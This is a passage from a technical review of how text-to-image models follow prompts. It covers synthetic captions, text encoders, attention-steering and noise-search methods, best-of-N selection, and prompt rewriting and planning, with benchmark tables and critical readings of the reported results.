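Betker and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, built a captioner that writes a description word by word from CLIP's vector for the image. Its first captions left out details, much as people's do, so they trained it further on a small set of long descriptions that covered surroundings, lettering, style and colour. Its caption for the bathtub image then included the wooden wall, three hanging lamps and a potted plant.

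One experiment compared three generators of the same design, trained on the same images but with different captions. The first used only the original captions, the second used 95% short synthetic captions, and the third used 95% long synthetic captions. Each then made 50,000 images. With original captions as prompts, the model trained on long captions reached a CLIP score (here the cosine similarity times 100) of about 27.1, against 26.8 for the one trained on original captions. The gap was much wider with long synthetic captions as prompts.

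The same captioner produced both the prompts and the training text, so the wider gap is less impressive than it seems. CLIP scores are also largely insensitive to word order, so neither result shows whether the models got better at matching attributes to objects or depicting relations.

Betker and colleagues kept some human captions because a generator learns patterns in its training captions, such as their length and punctuation, and may do badly on prompts written differently. They tried mixes with 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% synthetic captions. They dropped the 65% mix midway through training because its score was far behind. Among the others, the score rose with the share of synthetic captions, and they chose 95% for DALL-E 3.

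GPT-4 with vision judged 70% of DALL-E 3's images correct on DrawBench's short prompts, compared with 49% of DALL-E 2's. Betker and colleagues warn against attributing this difference to better captions alone, because DALL-E 3 had many other improvements that they didn't test separately.

### Stable Diffusion 3 and the length of captions

A clearer test comes from Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3. They trained two small versions of the model, one on original captions and one on an equal mix of original captions and synthetic ones from a vision-language model called CogVLM. They kept half of the originals in case the captioner didn't know some of the concepts in the images. These are the GenEval results:

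| Task | Original captions | Half synthetic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One object | 95.0% | 93.8% |
| Two objects | 41.4% | 52.5% |
| Counting | 33.4% | 41.6% |
| Colours | 71.5% | 68.1% |
| Position | 6.5% | 18.0% |
| Two objects with different colours | 11.8% | 24.8% |
| Overall | 43.3% | 49.8% |

The gains are in skills that models rarely learn from alt-text. The score for position nearly tripled, but it was still below 20%. The small drops for single objects and colours could be due to chance, since the difference between two models on a few hundred images has a standard error of two or three points.

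Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *i1*, ran more than 300 controlled experiments at Princeton to find out which design choices matter. In one set, they trained generators on different mixes of short and long synthetic captions, then tested them on GenEval's very short prompts in three forms:

| Long captions in training | Original prompt | Prompt repeated 12 times | Prompt expanded by a language model |
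| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

A model trained only on long captions scored just 0.17 on the original short prompts. Repeating each prompt, which adds length but no information, raised the score to 0.49, so much of the failure came from the prompts being too short. With expanded prompts, the same model did best of all. A generator therefore learns more from long captions but then needs longer prompts than users usually write, which is one reason companies rewrite prompts before generation.

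### SPRIGHT: captions about position

Chatterjee, Ben Melech Stan and colleagues (2024), in *Getting it Right*, used recaptioning specifically to add the spatial detail that captions often lack. The word "left" appeared in only 0.16% of the COCO captions they examined. They had a vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5, describe about 6 million images in two sentences each, focusing on the positions and sizes of objects. In the resulting dataset, SPRIGHT, "left" appears in 27% of the captions for the COCO images.

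They then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on 13,500 images, choosing at random between an ordinary caption and a spatial one each time. Another version used just 444 images, each with more than 18 objects. The table shows results on VISOR, a test of spatial relations between two objects:

| | Original model | 13,500 images | 444 crowded images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both objects present | 47.8% | 53.6% | 60.7% |
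| Relation correct when both are present | 63.2% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| Objects and relation all correct | 30.3% | 36.0% | 43.2% |

The last row is the product of the two above it, so we can separate the gains. In both versions, about two-thirds of the relative improvement from captions about position came from drawing both objects more often, and only a third from placing them correctly. Random placement would get the relation right about half the time, so 71% is still a modest result.

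The choice of images also mattered. On T2I-CompBench's spatial test, the original model scored 0.151. Training on 444 crowded images raised the score to 0.213, but training on 444 images with fewer than six objects lowered it to 0.131, even though both sets had spatial captions.

The score also depended heavily on the proportion of spatial captions. It was 0.154 with 25%, 0.178 with 50%, 0.161 with 75% and 0.140 with 100%. The model trained only on spatial captions often failed to draw the requested objects at all.

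### Do generators learn the captioner's mistakes?

Captioning models miscount and confuse positions too, so a generator trained on their captions may learn the same errors. Betker and colleagues give this as the reason DALL-E 3 was unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of" and "behind". Their captioner also invented species names for flowers and birds, and DALL-E 3 was unreliable at drawing particular species.

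SPRIGHT's captions also had many errors. People checked one random sentence from each of nearly 2,800 captions and marked about two-thirds correct. In an automatic check, LLaVA-1.5 checked its own captions claim by claim and rated 84% of the spatial claims correct. The two figures may not conflict much, because at that rate a sentence with two spatial claims would be entirely correct only about 70% of the time.

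Suppose a captioner swaps left and right a quarter of the time. Then a quarter of the images captioned "a cat to the left of a dog" show the cat on the right, and a generator that reproduces this pattern will put the cat on the right a quarter of the time. Guidance may reduce the error by favouring the more common arrangement. Even with these errors, the captions are much better to learn from than ones that never mention position. Consistent errors do more damage. If the captioner calls every group of more than five "several", the generator learns nothing about the difference between six and seven.

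Counting and position both improved in Esser and colleagues' test despite the captioner's mistakes, so those mistakes are better seen as a limit on what recaptioning can achieve than as a reason to avoid it. None of these studies measured that limit directly. Doing so would require images with known counts and positions, and generators trained on captions with different amounts of deliberate error.

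Developers can reduce some errors by giving the captioner more information. For collections of images that contain text, Zeng and colleagues put the correct text into the captioner's instructions. The captioner for Z-Image, a recent open model, transcribes the text in an image before writing its description, according to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026). Supplying correct counts and positions is harder because web images seldom come with them.

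Better captioners help too. Zeng and colleagues compared captions from five vision-language models and found that the choice of model substantially affected the generator. The captions that worked best also tended to be longer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of accuracy from that of length. A captioner can add detail without adding errors. The one in *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025) wrote captions 3.5 times as long as those of an earlier method, CapFusion, with a rate of invented details 8.6 percentage points lower. Training an image generator on such captions lowered FID by 13.3 on COCO and by 17.1 on another test, but FID doesn't measure whether each image matches its prompt.

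### From CLIP to language models

Long captions are of limited use if the text encoder can't process their full length. CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, including a start and an end token, which leaves 75 for the prompt, or roughly 55 to 60 English words. Software usually cuts off the rest, so GenOlympiad's prompts, which average 199 words, would lose about 70% of their text.

*A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023), which fine-tuned a generator on synthetic captions, suggests showing the model each image several times, with a different part of the caption each time. This could help with training, but the end of a user's long prompt would still be cut off. T5 and newer language models accept much longer texts.

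T5 has a longer window than CLIP, and it also represents sentences better. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, the 2022 paper on Imagen, the largest T5 encoder and CLIP did about equally well on simple COCO captions. On DrawBench's harder prompts, people preferred the images made with T5 for both their match to the prompt and their quality. T5's advantage may come partly from its size. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) puts T5's largest encoder at about 4.7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and the text network of a large CLIP model at 354 million.

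Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 added T5 to CLIP, and several later models replaced both with a general-purpose language model. Lumina-Image 2.0 uses Google's Gemma 2, as *oboro* (2025) notes, and Qwen-Image uses Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model. General-purpose language models follow complicated written instructions well, and developers hoped this ability would carry over to image generation.

Controlled tests give less support for replacing T5 with a large language model than the popularity of that change suggests. Most of these language models read from left to right, so in "a red cube" the vector for "red" can't reflect the word "cube", whereas T5's encoder reads in both directions. *A Comprehensive Study* found that vectors from only the last layer of a left-to-right model worked worse than T5's.

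Zeng and colleagues compared newer text encoders in otherwise identical generators. T5Gemma, a modern relative of T5, did better overall than the language models Qwen3 and Qwen3-VL and a recent CLIP-style encoder. Larger encoders weren't always better. But they took the Qwen models' vectors from the last layer, so their test may underestimate what these models can do.

### Joint text-image transformers

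With ordinary cross-attention, image regions take information from the text vectors, but the text vectors stay the same while the image develops. In Stable Diffusion 3, Esser and colleagues let the text vectors change too, by putting the text tokens and image patches into one sequence where each token can attend to all the others in every layer. The text and image have separate weights because their vectors represent very different things, but they share the attention step.

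In a comparison on about 12 million captioned web images, this design beat cross-attention on validation loss, CLIP score and FID. It also beat a joint transformer that uses a single set of weights for text and image.

Zeng and colleagues' experiments can be used to compare the effect of the text encoder with the effect of how the generator processes the encoder's output. All the models below were trained on the same images and captions for the same number of steps. Vision-language models scored them on DPG-Bench (long, detailed prompts), PRISM-Bench (prompt following and visual appeal) and LongText-Bench (lettering). The "connector" is the small network that converts the encoder's vectors into a form the generator can use.

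| Generator | DPG | PRISM | LongText |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-attention with T5Gemma-2B | 84.7 | 56.4 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B as the encoder instead | 82.3 | 52.2 | 0.08 |
| Two further encoders added | 85.4 | 58.8 | 0.27 |
| Larger connector | 86.3 | 58.7 | 0.41 |
| Joint transformer, separate weights | 86.8 | 58.3 | 0.44 |
| Joint transformer and larger connector | 87.7 | 60.7 | 0.58 |

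Small differences in these scores mean little, because feeding the same text vectors in twice through one connector, which adds no information, shifted the three scores by 0.3, 0.6 and 0.01.

The larger connector adds only about 2% to the generator's size, but it matched or beat two extra encoders on DPG and PRISM and did far better on lettering. When Zeng and colleagues sent two copies of the same encoder's output through separate connectors, the lettering score rose to 0.31, so most of the gain from adding encoders may come from the extra connectors. An equally large addition on the image side helped much less.

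The connector also brought the cross-attention model close to the plain joint transformer. Some of the benefit of joint attention may therefore come from processing the text further inside the generator, which fits Spingarn and colleagues' finding that newer image networks do much of the parsing themselves. The joint transformer still did better when both models had the larger connector, so this extra processing doesn't account for the whole benefit. The joint model in the table has about 40% more parameters, but the joint design also did best when Zeng and colleagues compared models of similar size.

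### What vendors don't publish

Outside such experiments, it is hard to tell how much each change contributed, because new models usually combine several. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes captions that cover attributes and spatial relations and transcribe visible text. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era*, ByteDance attributes much of Seedream 3.0's gain in prompt following to better training data, including closer agreement between text and layout. Zeng and colleagues point out that neither developer published thorough tests of its design choices. Without those tests or the training data, outsiders can't check how much the captions, the encoder or the architecture helped.

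Zeng and colleagues trained their own 3-billion-parameter model entirely on publicly available images, using only long captions. It has a joint transformer and one text encoder with a larger connector. It scored 86.7 on DPG and 0.92 on LongText, slightly below Qwen-Image (20 billion parameters), which scored 88.3 and 0.94, and above FLUX.1-dev (12 billion), which scored 83.8 and 0.61.

Training data and resolution also contributed to the success with lettering. Models trained without text-rich images did poorly on it, and further training at 512 instead of 256 pixels raised the LongText score from 0.75 to 0.92. The scores are also a poor guide to how good the pictures look. Zeng and colleagues relied on automatic tests, and they acknowledge that their model's images have noticeably worse overall visual quality than those of the leading open models.

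## What can be corrected while the image is being generated?

Better captions and encoders help only if developers train a model with them. Other methods work on a model that is already trained and change neither its weights nor the prompt. They adjust the partly generated image, the guidance or the starting noise, or they generate many images and keep the best.

### Attend-and-Excite

Early versions of Stable Diffusion often drew only one of two requested animals. Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023), in *Attend-and-Excite*, blamed cross-attention, because nothing guarantees that every object word gets strong attention somewhere in the image. With "a cat and a frog", every patch may attend mainly to other words than "frog", and the picture then has no frog. Their method adds a correction to each of the early steps:

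1. The program runs the network on the noisy latent and averages its attention maps into one 16 by 16 grid per word. It leaves out the marker that opens the prompt, which absorbs a lot of attention, and rescales the rest.
2. It smooths the grid of each object word, so that a single stray patch doesn't count as an object.
3. It finds the highest value in each grid. The object with the lowest peak is the most neglected.
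4. It calculates how each number in the latent would have to change to raise that peak, and shifts the latent slightly in that direction.
5. It runs the network again on the shifted latent and removes noise as usual.

In symbols, the program lowers this loss:

> loss = max over object words *s* of [1 − peak attention of *s*]

If attention to "cat" peaks at 0.7 and attention to "frog" at 0.1, the loss is 0.9 and the nudge is meant to raise only the attention to "frog". If the peak for "frog" later exceeds the peak for "cat", the next nudge is meant to raise attention to "cat" instead.

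The corrections stop after 25 of the 50 steps because later steps don't move objects. At three of those steps, the program repeats the nudge until every object's peak reaches a minimum, which is 0.05 the first time, 0.5 the second and 0.8 the third. The minimum starts low because pushing harder at the start could produce a latent unlike any the network was trained on, and an incoherent picture.

In a study with 65 people, Attend-and-Excite got 91% of the votes for prompts with two animals, compared with 2% for plain Stable Diffusion and 7% for the better of two other methods. For prompts with coloured objects, it got about 77%. Colours improved even though the loss does not include a term for them, probably because the text encoder has already mixed "blue" into the vector for "cat".

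A high attention peak is weak evidence of how many objects an image contains or how they are arranged, since one apple can produce the same peak as nine. Chefer and colleagues list relations such as "riding on" as unsolved. Unusual pairs, such as an elephant with a sombrero, sometimes looked less realistic.

### Tying adjectives to nouns

In *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models*, Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of nudge for attribute binding. Their method, SynGen, first runs a grammar parser on the prompt. For "a pink sunflower and a yellow flamingo", the parser pairs "pink" with "sunflower" and "yellow" with "flamingo". The loss then pulls the attention maps of each pair together and pushes them away from the maps of all other words.

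Human raters checked the attributes one by one:

| Prompts | Attribute | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Attend-and-Excite | SynGen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple colour prompts | On the right object | 59% | 82% | 95% |
| | On a wrong object | 69% | 64% | 24% |
| Unusual modifiers | On the right object | 48% | 52% | 75% |
| | On a wrong object | 30% | 32% | 19% |
| Captions with several colours | On the right object | 53% | 56% | 64% |
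| | On a wrong object | 27% | 26% | 14% |

The same attribute can count in both rows, for example when both the sunflower and the flamingo are pink. SynGen's clearest advantage is in stopping this kind of leakage. But when the modifiers were unusual, it left out 16% of objects, compared with 11% for Attend-and-Excite.

Attend-and-Excite and SynGen more than double the time per image, from 4 seconds with plain Stable Diffusion to 8.8 and 9.8 seconds respectively. Attend-and-Excite also needs a list of the object words, from the user or from software that finds nouns. SynGen depends on its parser and does nothing for word pairs the parser misses. The ADAPT method of Lee and colleagues needs a language model to supply a more common version of a rare request, then uses attention peaks to decide when to switch to the rare wording.

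### Letting the background clear first

Ordinary generation removes noise at the same rate everywhere, so while an object takes shape, its surroundings are just as unclear. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous Denoising Diffusion Models for Aligning Text-to-Image Generation*, argue that this makes objects harder to draw correctly. Their method, AsynDM, clears the background first. At each step it marks the places where attention to an object word is above that word's average, and these places follow a slower schedule. After step *i* of *T*, the remaining noise steps are:

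> background: *T* − *i*
>
> objects: *T* − *i*²/*T*

Halfway through a 50-step generation, the background has 25 noise steps left and the objects have 37.5, but both reach zero at the end. If the gap between them gets too wide, the background stays grainy, so in practice the program blends the two schedules.

A slower schedule might help even without the split between objects and background. Hu and colleagues therefore also applied it to the whole image. The table shows how well a vision-language model thought the images matched 40 prompts about animals doing human activities, on a scale from 0 to 9:

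| Base model | Ordinary schedule | Slower schedule everywhere | AsynDM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 4.94 | 5.07 | 5.52 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 6.66 | 6.84 | 7.28 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 6.88 | 7.07 | 7.22 |

On the two older models, most of the gain comes from treating objects and background differently. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, more than half comes from the slower schedule alone, as does almost all of the gain in ImageReward score (1.51 with the ordinary schedule, 1.64 with either the slower schedule alone or AsynDM). AsynDM adds little time because it needs no gradients and no second run of the network. Generating 1,280 images took 86 minutes instead of 78.

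Other researchers have revised classifier-free guidance itself, which amplifies the whole prompt equally. In the same test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, S-CFG and Z-Sampling scored 5.04 and 5.02, slightly above ordinary guidance. CFG++, which tries to keep guided images close to those the model has learned to produce, scored only 4.45. Hu and colleagues chose the settings for these rival methods, so CFG++ might do better with more tuning.

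### Drawing the picture twice

Kamali, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *ODC*, correct the text vectors after seeing a first attempt. ODC stands for Orthogonal Drift Correction. The program generates an image, and a model called BLIP-2 converts the image and the prompt into comparable vectors, much as CLIP does. The difference between the vectors is the "drift". The program keeps only the part at right angles to the prompt:

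> drift = image vector − prompt vector
>
> off-topic part = drift − (drift's component along the prompt vector)

The method picks the words and phrases closest to the off-topic part of the image's drift from the prompt, using a list of about 323,000. It encodes them with the generator's own text encoders, subtracts some of the result from the prompt's vectors, and generates the image again. For a prompt describing a Victorian astronaut playing the violin in a greenhouse, this removed the extra violinists that appeared in the first image. The method seems better suited to removing unwanted objects than to restoring missing ones, because it discards the part of the drift that shows what the image lacks.

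On Stable Diffusion XL, ODC raised the CLIP score (times 100) from 30.3 to 31.8 on Kamali and colleagues' own prompts and from 30.8 to 32.5 on a public set. On FLUX.1 [schnell], a fast version of FLUX.1, the gains were only 0.5 and 0.3. Stable Diffusion XL's score for spatial relations fell slightly.

Twelve people also compared images for 50 prompts. They called 31% of the pairs a tie and preferred ODC's image in 62% of the rest. The reported margin of error, about five percentage points either way, was calculated as if the votes were independent. The real uncertainty is larger because the same 12 people judged the same 50 prompts.

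ODC takes 7.6 seconds per image instead of 3.6, enough time to generate two ordinary images and keep the better one. Kamali and colleagues tested a similar alternative, in which they generated one plain image and another with the off-topic words listed as things to avoid, then kept the one with the higher CLIP score. On Stable Diffusion XL, ODC's single corrected image scored higher. On the newer FLUX.1 [schnell], the two methods tied on one set of prompts and ODC lost on the other (31.5 against 31.8). Choosing by CLIP score favours the two-image method in this comparison, but it isn't clear that ODC helps FLUX.1 [schnell] more than generating a second image does.

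### Searching for better starting noise

The starting noise strongly influences the layout, so another option is to improve the noise before generation begins. The noise projector of Tong and colleagues does this with a trained network. *InitNO* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) needs no training and searches for better noise separately for each image.

InitNO runs only the first step, then checks that every object word has an attention peak above 0.8 and that the regions for different objects don't overlap much. Overlap tends to produce blends, such as an apple merged with a pear. If the noise fails either check, the program adjusts its mean and spread, with a penalty for moving away from the noise distribution the generator was trained on. After 50 failed adjustments it draws new noise, and after five such rounds it uses the best noise found.

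Twelve volunteers chose InitNO's image 63% of the time, compared with 14% for Attend-and-Excite and 4% for plain Stable Diffusion 1.4. They judged attractiveness and faithfulness to the prompt together, so the votes don't measure faithfulness alone. The average generation time rose from 8.3 to 18.9 seconds. In *CoCoNO*, Sundaram, Pal and colleagues (2024) found that InitNO still often left out an object or blended two, as in a dolphin with a turtle's face. They added two further attention losses to prevent this.

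Attention is only an indirect sign of what the finished picture will show. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) instead scores the finished picture, using CLIP and three models that predict human preferences. It then calculates how to change the starting noise to raise the combined score, and repeats this up to 50 times. Tracing the effect of the noise through dozens of generation steps is slow and unstable, and earlier methods needed 10 to 40 minutes per image. *ReNO* avoids this by using generators that produce an image in one step, which cuts the time to 20 to 50 seconds. People preferred the results to those of Stable Diffusion XL by almost two to one.

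### Best-of-N and the SANA 1.5 result

The simplest method is to generate *N* images from different seeds and let a scoring model choose. It needs no access to the generator's internals, so it also works with commercial systems. If each image is correct with probability *q*, independently of the others, then:

> P(at least one correct image) = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ

A model that succeeds 4% of the time would produce at least one correct image in 56% of batches of 20 and 98% of batches of 100, but recognising a correct image is harder than generating one.

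The best-known demonstration comes from Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SANA 1.5*. They first tried spending more computing on extra denoising steps, but misplaced objects stayed where they were. They then generated 2,048 images per prompt and had a small vision-language model answer "yes" or "no" to whether each one matched. Images met in pairs, as in a tournament. A "yes" beat a "no", and if the answers were the same, the image with the higher confidence won. These are the GenEval scores, with the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5 for comparison:

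| Task | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | With selection | SANA 1.5 | With selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Colours | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Position | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Two objects with different colours | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Overall | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

When the best of several images is selected, Stable Diffusion 1.5 beats a single image from SANA 1.5, so even a weak model can apparently draw most of these scenes occasionally. But with selection, SANA 1.5 still fails 13% of the prompts for two objects with different colours. If every such prompt had a 65% chance of success per image, five tries would almost always produce a correct one, so either some prompts almost never work or the judge passes over correct images.

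The gain is expensive. Xie and colleagues give the cost as 49,140 billion operations to generate an image and twice 4,518 billion to judge it. If the program keeps one image per prompt, that image costs:

> 2,048 × (49,140 + 2 × 4,518) billion ≈ 119 million billion operations

This is about 2,400 times the cost of generating a single image. At 4.2 seconds per image on one A100, a data-centre graphics card, generation alone takes almost two and a half hours per prompt. GenEval's 553 prompts would keep the card busy for 55 days. (Keeping several of the top images would divide the cost among them.)

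Smaller batches are more practical. Xie and colleagues describe the improvement as roughly log-linear, which means each doubling of *N* adds about the same amount to the score. Going from 1 to 2,048 images takes 11 doublings and adds 0.15, so 16 images should give a score of about 0.86.

Judging accounts for only about 16% of the operations here, but a much larger share for one-step generators. Normally, the program decodes each candidate into pixels, which the judge then encodes again. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues, 2026) avoids both steps by using a judge that reads the generator's internal state. For small batches, this cut the combined time for generating and judging by 63%. With the same time budget as a standard judge, it improved the GenEval result by 2.7%.

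### When selection rewards the judge's mistakes

The judge can make a mistake on each of the *N* images it checks. Suppose it rejects 10% of correct images and accepts 10% of incorrect ones. If 81% of the candidates are correct, 97% of the images it accepts will be correct. If only 4% are correct, that share falls to 27%, because the judge accepts more incorrect images than correct ones. Generating more candidates doesn't change these shares. Picking the image with the highest confidence helps only if the judge is less confident when it is wrong, and a larger batch is more likely to contain an incorrect image that it accepts with high confidence.

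*Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) says that success depends on choosing an appropriate scoring model. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) suggests training a better scoring model on generated samples, which could serve as adversarial examples (inputs that exploit a scoring model's weaknesses).

ReNO is even more exposed to flaws in a scoring model, because it calculates which changes to the noise will raise the score. The highest-scoring noise might produce a picture that people wouldn't like, so Eyring and colleagues combine several scoring models, keep the noise close to its normal distribution and stop early.

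SANA 1.5's GenEval score of 0.96 has a related weakness. Xie and colleagues trained their judge on images that GenEval's own detector had labelled as right or wrong. They kept the test prompts out of the training data, but the same detector later graded the images the judge selected. The judge has probably learned the detector's errors, so it will favour images that the detector wrongly marks as correct. Some of the increase must be real, since these errors alone could hardly raise the position score from 0.59 to 0.96, but measuring how much would require human labels on the selected images.

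### Do these methods still help newer models?

Attend-and-Excite no longer reliably improves images. When Kamali and colleagues adapted it to Stable Diffusion XL, it scored slightly below the plain model on most measures, including attribute binding (0.436 against 0.442). Automatic scores can miss improvements that people would notice, and a competitor's adaptation may not be the best possible, but the method's large lead from 2023 is gone. Using a better generator can also help more than steering an old one. In Lee and colleagues' comparison on rare concepts, SynGen, which steers an older generator, scored 44.1, while plain Stable Diffusion 3 scored 61.5.

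Corrections designed for newer networks do better. Lee and colleagues improved results on Stable Diffusion 3, and Baek and colleagues did so on FLUX.1-dev. But both gains were on prompts that the base model often gets wrong. A strong model makes fewer mistakes on simpler prompts, so doubling the generation time to correct them is harder to justify.

These steering experiments used open models from 2024. Users of closed commercial systems can't adjust attention maps or starting noise, so they are left with best-of-N. It should work well for a request that the system gets right one time in three, provided the judge can tell which images are correct. If the request is for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131, correct candidates are rare, and a judge that miscounts dice will usually pick a wrong one.

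## Does it help to have a language model rewrite or plan the picture?

A language model can process a request before it reaches the image model. In the simplest version, called prompt rewriting, the language model expands the user's prompt and the image model generates a picture from the expanded text. This needs no access to the image model's internals, so it works with commercial systems, some of which already do it by default. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the main model behind its image tool revises each prompt "for improved performance". Developers can read the revised text afterwards.

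### Longer prompts for models trained on long captions

Kamath and colleagues give examples of rewritten GenEval prompts from the developers of Bagel. In one, "a photo of two backpacks" becomes a paragraph about two medium-sized backpacks standing side by side on a wooden floor, one black and one navy blue.

Rewriting like this helps partly because generators trained on long captions do badly on very short prompts, as Zeng and colleagues found. The expanded text also describes each backpack separately instead of relying on the word "two", and it usually gives each object its own sentence, which probably makes the generator less likely to apply a colour to the wrong object.

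Kamath and colleagues measured the effect with human judges, who always compared the image with the original prompt, so the added details did not count for or against the image. On GenEval 2, where GPT-4o wrote the expansions, an image had to get every atom of the original prompt right.

| Model | GenEval, original | GenEval, rewritten | GenEval 2, original | GenEval 2, rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
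| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 75.2 | 85.9 | 14.0 | 15.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.0 | 92.8 | 14.3 | 19.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 73.1 | 95.3 | 15.3 | 29.5 |
| Bagel | 87.7 | 95.1 | 16.0 | 22.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 94.8 | 26.8 | 35.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 96.7 | 31.0 | 32.3 |

On GenEval, rewriting the prompts cut FLUX.1-dev's failures from 27% to 5% and Gemini's from 7% to 3%. With rewritten prompts, FLUX.1-dev, the older model, did better than Gemini with the original ones. So a large part of FLUX.1-dev's apparent weakness came from a mismatch between short prompts and its training.

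On the harder GenEval 2 prompts, FLUX.1-dev's success rate nearly doubled, but it still failed 70% of the time. Gemini's gain of 1.3 points could easily be due to chance in a sample of 400 images. Gemini may have gained so little because it is itself a language model and already does similar work before it draws.

### Solving the task before drawing it

A capable language model can do more than add detail to a prompt. Hu and colleagues tested two rewriters with GPT-Image-2.5 on GenOlympiad, their collection of prompts that current models usually fail. The rewriters were PromptEnhancer-32B, which was trained specifically to rewrite prompts, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. The table gives strict scores, for which an image must pass every hard question.

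| Axis | Original prompt | PromptEnhancer-32B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latent computation | 6.5 | 15.2 | 55.8 |
| Text fidelity | 30.4 | 26.9 | 62.2 |
| Long-range consistency | 9.8 | 11.0 | 27.2 |
| Physical consistency | 8.1 | 8.3 | 25.0 |
| Quantity and precision | 13.2 | 16.7 | 24.3 |
| World knowledge | 6.8 | 6.8 | 17.8 |
| Counterfactual instructions | 23.0 | 21.3 | 33.0 |
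| Symbolic systems | 20.5 | 19.8 | 30.4 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 18.4 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| Overall | 14.9 | 15.1 | 33.0 |

Rewriting by GPT-5.6 Sol helped most where it could work out the answer in words. If a prompt asks for 23 dice that add up to 131, a rewriter can specify twenty sixes, two fives and a one. The image model then doesn't have to do the arithmetic, although it still has to draw exactly 23 dice. If a prompt asks for a page of rhymes, the rewriter can compose the lines so that the image model only has to copy them. PromptEnhancer-32B presumably added detail to the descriptions without solving the problems in them.

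Hu and colleagues had tried to keep such tasks out. One prompt they rejected describes three 100 ml cups under taps that run at 0, 3 and 10 ml per second, and the picture must show the water levels after eight seconds. A rewriter can calculate 0, 24 and 80 ml and describe one empty cup, one about a quarter full and one four-fifths full. Another rejected prompt describes a microwave seen only from the front, with a note stuck to its back. The rewriter can leave out the note. Leaving objects out should also help with negation, since a model is less likely to draw a lamp if its prompt never mentions one.

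Rewriting prompts with GPT-5.6 Sol helped on every axis except spatial reasoning, where the score fell from 18.4 to 12.5. Hu and colleagues describe this as a "very limited" gain. With roughly 90 tasks per axis, a drop of that size could be due to chance. Still, three-point perspective is hard to describe in a paragraph, and even with a good description, the image model has to construct it.

### Plans made of boxes

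A plan can also specify the layout directly. Two 2023 systems cited by Mun and colleagues, LayoutGPT and LLM-grounded Diffusion, have a language model list the objects and give each one a box. For "three apples to the left of a vase", the plan would give coordinates for three small boxes on the left and a tall one on the right. An image generator that accepts such layouts then draws each object inside its box.

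A language model that plans the picture as a set of boxes takes over counting and positioning, which it handles more easily than the image generator does, and a program can check the plan before the image is generated. But a box records only an object's position and size, so it can't distinguish a cat looking at a dog from a cat looking away. Relations such as "riding" or "tied to" involve overlapping boxes that could fit several scenes. The generator may also put two apples in a box meant for one.

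### A draft to inspect and correct

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DraCo*, argue that any plan in words is too vague for something as detailed as an image, and use a rough picture as the plan instead. Their system builds on Bagel, which can both generate and interpret images. It works in three steps:

1. The model draws a small draft, 384 by 384 pixels.
2. It looks at the draft, compares it with the prompt and writes down what to change. In one example, the prompt asked for seven apples and the draft had nine, so the model wrote that the top and bottom-left apples should go.
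3. It draws the final image at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from the prompt, the draft and the written correction.

Bagel couldn't do the last step reliably without further training. It ignored the corrections or drew an entirely new picture. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained it on more than 240,000 examples of drafts with corrected images, including ones where the correction removes some of several identical objects or swaps two objects' positions. They also extended classifier-free guidance so that the draft and the instructions have separate weights:

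> guided prediction = prediction with no input + 2 × (prediction with draft only − prediction with no input) + 6 × (prediction with draft, prompt and correction − prediction with draft only)

The larger weight on the last term favours the correction over the draft where the two conflict. The model also receives only a high-level encoding of the draft, without its fine detail. When Jiang and colleagues included the detail, the GenEval score fell from 0.86 to 0.84, and flaws in the draft carried over into the final images. The size of the draft mattered more, with a score of 0.76 at 128 pixels because objects were too small to plan or check.

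Jiang and colleagues report GenEval scores of 0.78 for plain Bagel, 0.82 for Bagel with a written plan and 0.86 for DraCo. However, the six task scores they list for plain Bagel average 0.82, not 0.78, and are identical to those for Bagel with a written plan. So DraCo's true gain over plain Bagel may be closer to four points than eight. Some of that gain may also come from DraCo's extra training.

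On GenEval++, a harder test, DraCo scored 0.40, plain Bagel 0.37 and Bagel with a written plan 0.35. The scores are consistent with a test of about 280 prompts, so gaps this small could be due to chance, but they give no evidence that a written plan helps Bagel with hard combinations. The evidence for planning is stronger on ImagineBench, a test of unusual scenes. There, a written plan raised Bagel's score from 6.20 to 6.93, which is most of the gain DraCo made with its draft (7.11).

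### Checking each requirement and choosing a repair

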